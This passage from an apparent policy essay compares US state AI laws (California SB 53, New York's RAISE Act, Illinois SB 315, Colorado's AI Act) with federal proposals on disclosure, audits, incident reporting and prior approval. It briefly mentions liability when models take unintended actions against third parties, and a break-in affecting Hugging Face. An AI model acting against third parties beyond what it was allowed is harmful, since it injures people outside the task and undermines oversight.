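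Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This partly fills a gap left by laws that apply only when a model is released. But these summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from California's public records law. Yale's students could ask Connecticut for records about its algorithms and dispute the refusals, but a student in California will get only an annual summary of incidents, without company names, starting in 2027. One reason for the secrecy is that a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could help the next attacker.

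The whistleblower rules prohibit developers from using contracts or retaliation to silence certain employees who warn the authorities or a responsible colleague. According to a supporters' letter quoted by the California Senate Rules Committee, the protection covers warnings about catastrophic risks as well as violations of the law, as the working group had suggested.

SB 53 does much less to help outsiders verify what a developer publishes. It requires a developer to describe its use of outside evaluators, but a developer that used none could say so and comply. The law also does not protect independent researchers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes mid-2025 amendments that would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits.

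The deletion extends to the law's statement of purpose. One of the working group's principles listed whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and public information as key ways to increase transparency. SB 53 repeats that sentence almost exactly but leaves out third-party evaluation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act initially called for more independent oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual independent audit among its requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

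In March 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A lab will normally have to tell New York within 72 hours of discovering an incident but can wait another week and a half to tell California. Early reports may be less accurate, but they give officials time to warn other companies.

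New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. This gives administrative law a larger role than it has under SB 53. The office could specify what a useful incident report contains without new legislation. However, it would normally have to let the public comment first, and a developer could ask a state court to strike down a rule as arbitrary.

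Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 and effective at the start of 2027, revived the audit requirement that California abandoned. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have. How much they achieve will depend on the standard auditors use. California's auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, so a company with a weak protocol could have passed.

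### A law for deployed systems

Colorado legislators started from deployed systems when they wrote the state's AI Act, passed in 2024. It addressed software that makes or substantially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Both the developer and the business using the software would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The business would also have to assess the system's effects every year and tell people when software was helping to decide their case. After an unfavorable decision, it would have to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong information and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human.

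Most of these protections come from the traditions the centers worked in. The notice, reasons and appeal resemble Citron's due process for automated decisions, extended to private companies. The concern about unequal effects comes from civil rights law, and reasonable care comes from negligence law. If a landlord's software wrongly turned down a tenant, Colorado's law would offer her an explanation and a chance to correct the record. SB 53 gives individuals none of these protections, even when the software runs on a frontier model.

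Colorado's law and SB 53 both make companies write down how they manage risk, and both leave enforcement to the state instead of letting injured people sue under the statute. But Colorado's duties depend on how a business uses software, while SB 53's depend on the size of the model and its developer. A bank using a small scoring program could therefore face all of Colorado's duties and have none under SB 53.

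In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the state's AI law from February 1 to June 30, 2026, which gave lawmakers another session to revise it. The duties passed in 2024 therefore show what the state first chose, but they aren't a reliable guide to a business's present obligations there.

### The federal proposals

Federal proposals go much further than the state laws, though none had become law by December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

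The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July. It required independent audits and incident reports, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, noted that it would take precedence over new state laws on those subjects. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called an earlier draft from the same sponsors the best federal framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides state law. It also sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

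Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organizations for testing. Their results would have to hold up in court if a developer challenged a refusal.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face would have had a claim after the July break-in.

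The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow officials to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, which they regard as its biggest weakness, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

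Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, so audits may arrive before any of these bills do.

The table traces the main duties to five traditions: disclosure, reason-giving, audit, liability and prior approval.

| Duty | Law or proposal | Tradition | Precedent in the centers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
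| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Disclosure | Partial: impact assessments for public software |
| Publish risk assessments at release | California, New York | Disclosure | Yes: Katyal's impact statements |
| Justify changes to the framework | California, New York | Reason-giving | Yes, but without a court to review the reasons |
| Report serious incidents | California, New York, Illinois | Disclosure | Yes, recent: Stanford work by Guha and colleagues |
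| Protect whistleblowers | California | Disclosure | Slight: Lessig's work for OpenAI employees |
| Report risks from internal use | California | Disclosure | None |
| Undergo annual outside audits | Illinois | Audit | Yes: audits of hiring software and face recognition |
| Pay for a model's unintended actions | SAFE AI Act draft | Liability | Yes: Ayres and Balkin |
| Get approval before release | MONITOR Act | Prior approval | Slight: Tutt, a former Yale fellow |
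| Admit government evaluators | SAFE AI Act draft | Audit, prior approval | None |
| Limit the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI Act draft | Prior approval | None |

Disclosure and auditing carry over to frontier AI laws most easily because neither requires an injured person. The rights to notice and a hearing do not carry over, since someone who might die in a future pandemic has no individual decision to appeal. Disclosure is also less useful for frontier AI. An Idaho patient who saw her budget calculation could tell if it left out a need, but without testing a lab's model, almost nobody can check the lab's claim that it won't help make a weapon. The audits that California and New York dropped therefore matter more for frontier models than they would for a benefits formula.

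### Who supplied the tools

A match between an old legal idea and a new duty doesn't prove that one led to the other. The centers' scholars may have supplied the tools for governing frontier models, or safety researchers and AI companies may have developed them and lawyers then adapted them for legislation.

The case for the centers rests mainly on the California report. SB 53 cites the working group with approval and copies another of its principles word for word. Research on deployed systems also clearly influenced the statute in one case. Bommasani and colleagues argued that outsiders should be able to verify which companies a law covers, citing the study of New York City's hiring-software law, which had left employers to decide whether it covered them. SB 53 requires California's technology department to consider whether outsiders can verify this when it recommends changes to the law's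 definitions each year.

The department will need to consider such changes because the working group warned against relying on computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing power, and a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations wouldn't count as a frontier model under SB 53.

But the most important duty, the safety framework, came from the companies. SB 53 says that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that the law is needed because not all of them report enough. Many of the other ideas were in SB 1047 before the working group existed. The law firm ZwillGen lists outside audits and 72-hour incident reports among the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 left out. The concern about employees' freedom to speak also came partly from inside the industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy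 and Consumer Protection opened an analysis of SB 1047 with the 2024 letter in which AI company employees asked for a right to warn the public.

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action were SB 53's official sponsors. Its supporters included AI safety organizations such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, along with labor unions and privacy advocates. None of the five schools' technology centers is listed among the sponsors or supporters. Their absence is weak evidence, because Berkman Klein takes no positions on policy and other academic centers may also avoid endorsing bills.

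The evidence suggests that the state laws' central duty and focus on catastrophe came from the companies and safety researchers. The centers' scholars had more influence on how the public would learn about the risks and on whom the law should cover. Aviation regulators and Congress had already used incident reporting and whistleblower protection for decades, so neither group invented them.

Politics also shaped the choice of tools. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), which Cuéllar leads, found that state bills shifted from liability toward transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Whatever scholars recommended, legislators who needed Newsom's signature had good reason to leave out the provisions most like those in SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

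The drafting records could settle much of this, especially the early drafts of SB 1047, the sponsors' memos to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, and the changes to SB 53 between May and September 2025. If the list of topics for a safety framework first appeared in a memo citing a lab's own policy, the list came from the companies. If the drafters were working from earlier bills on impact assessments for hiring or benefits software, the centers' tradition had more influence. The records might also show who removed the audits, and whether they doubted that competent auditors would exist by 2030 or just wanted a bill that Newsom would sign.
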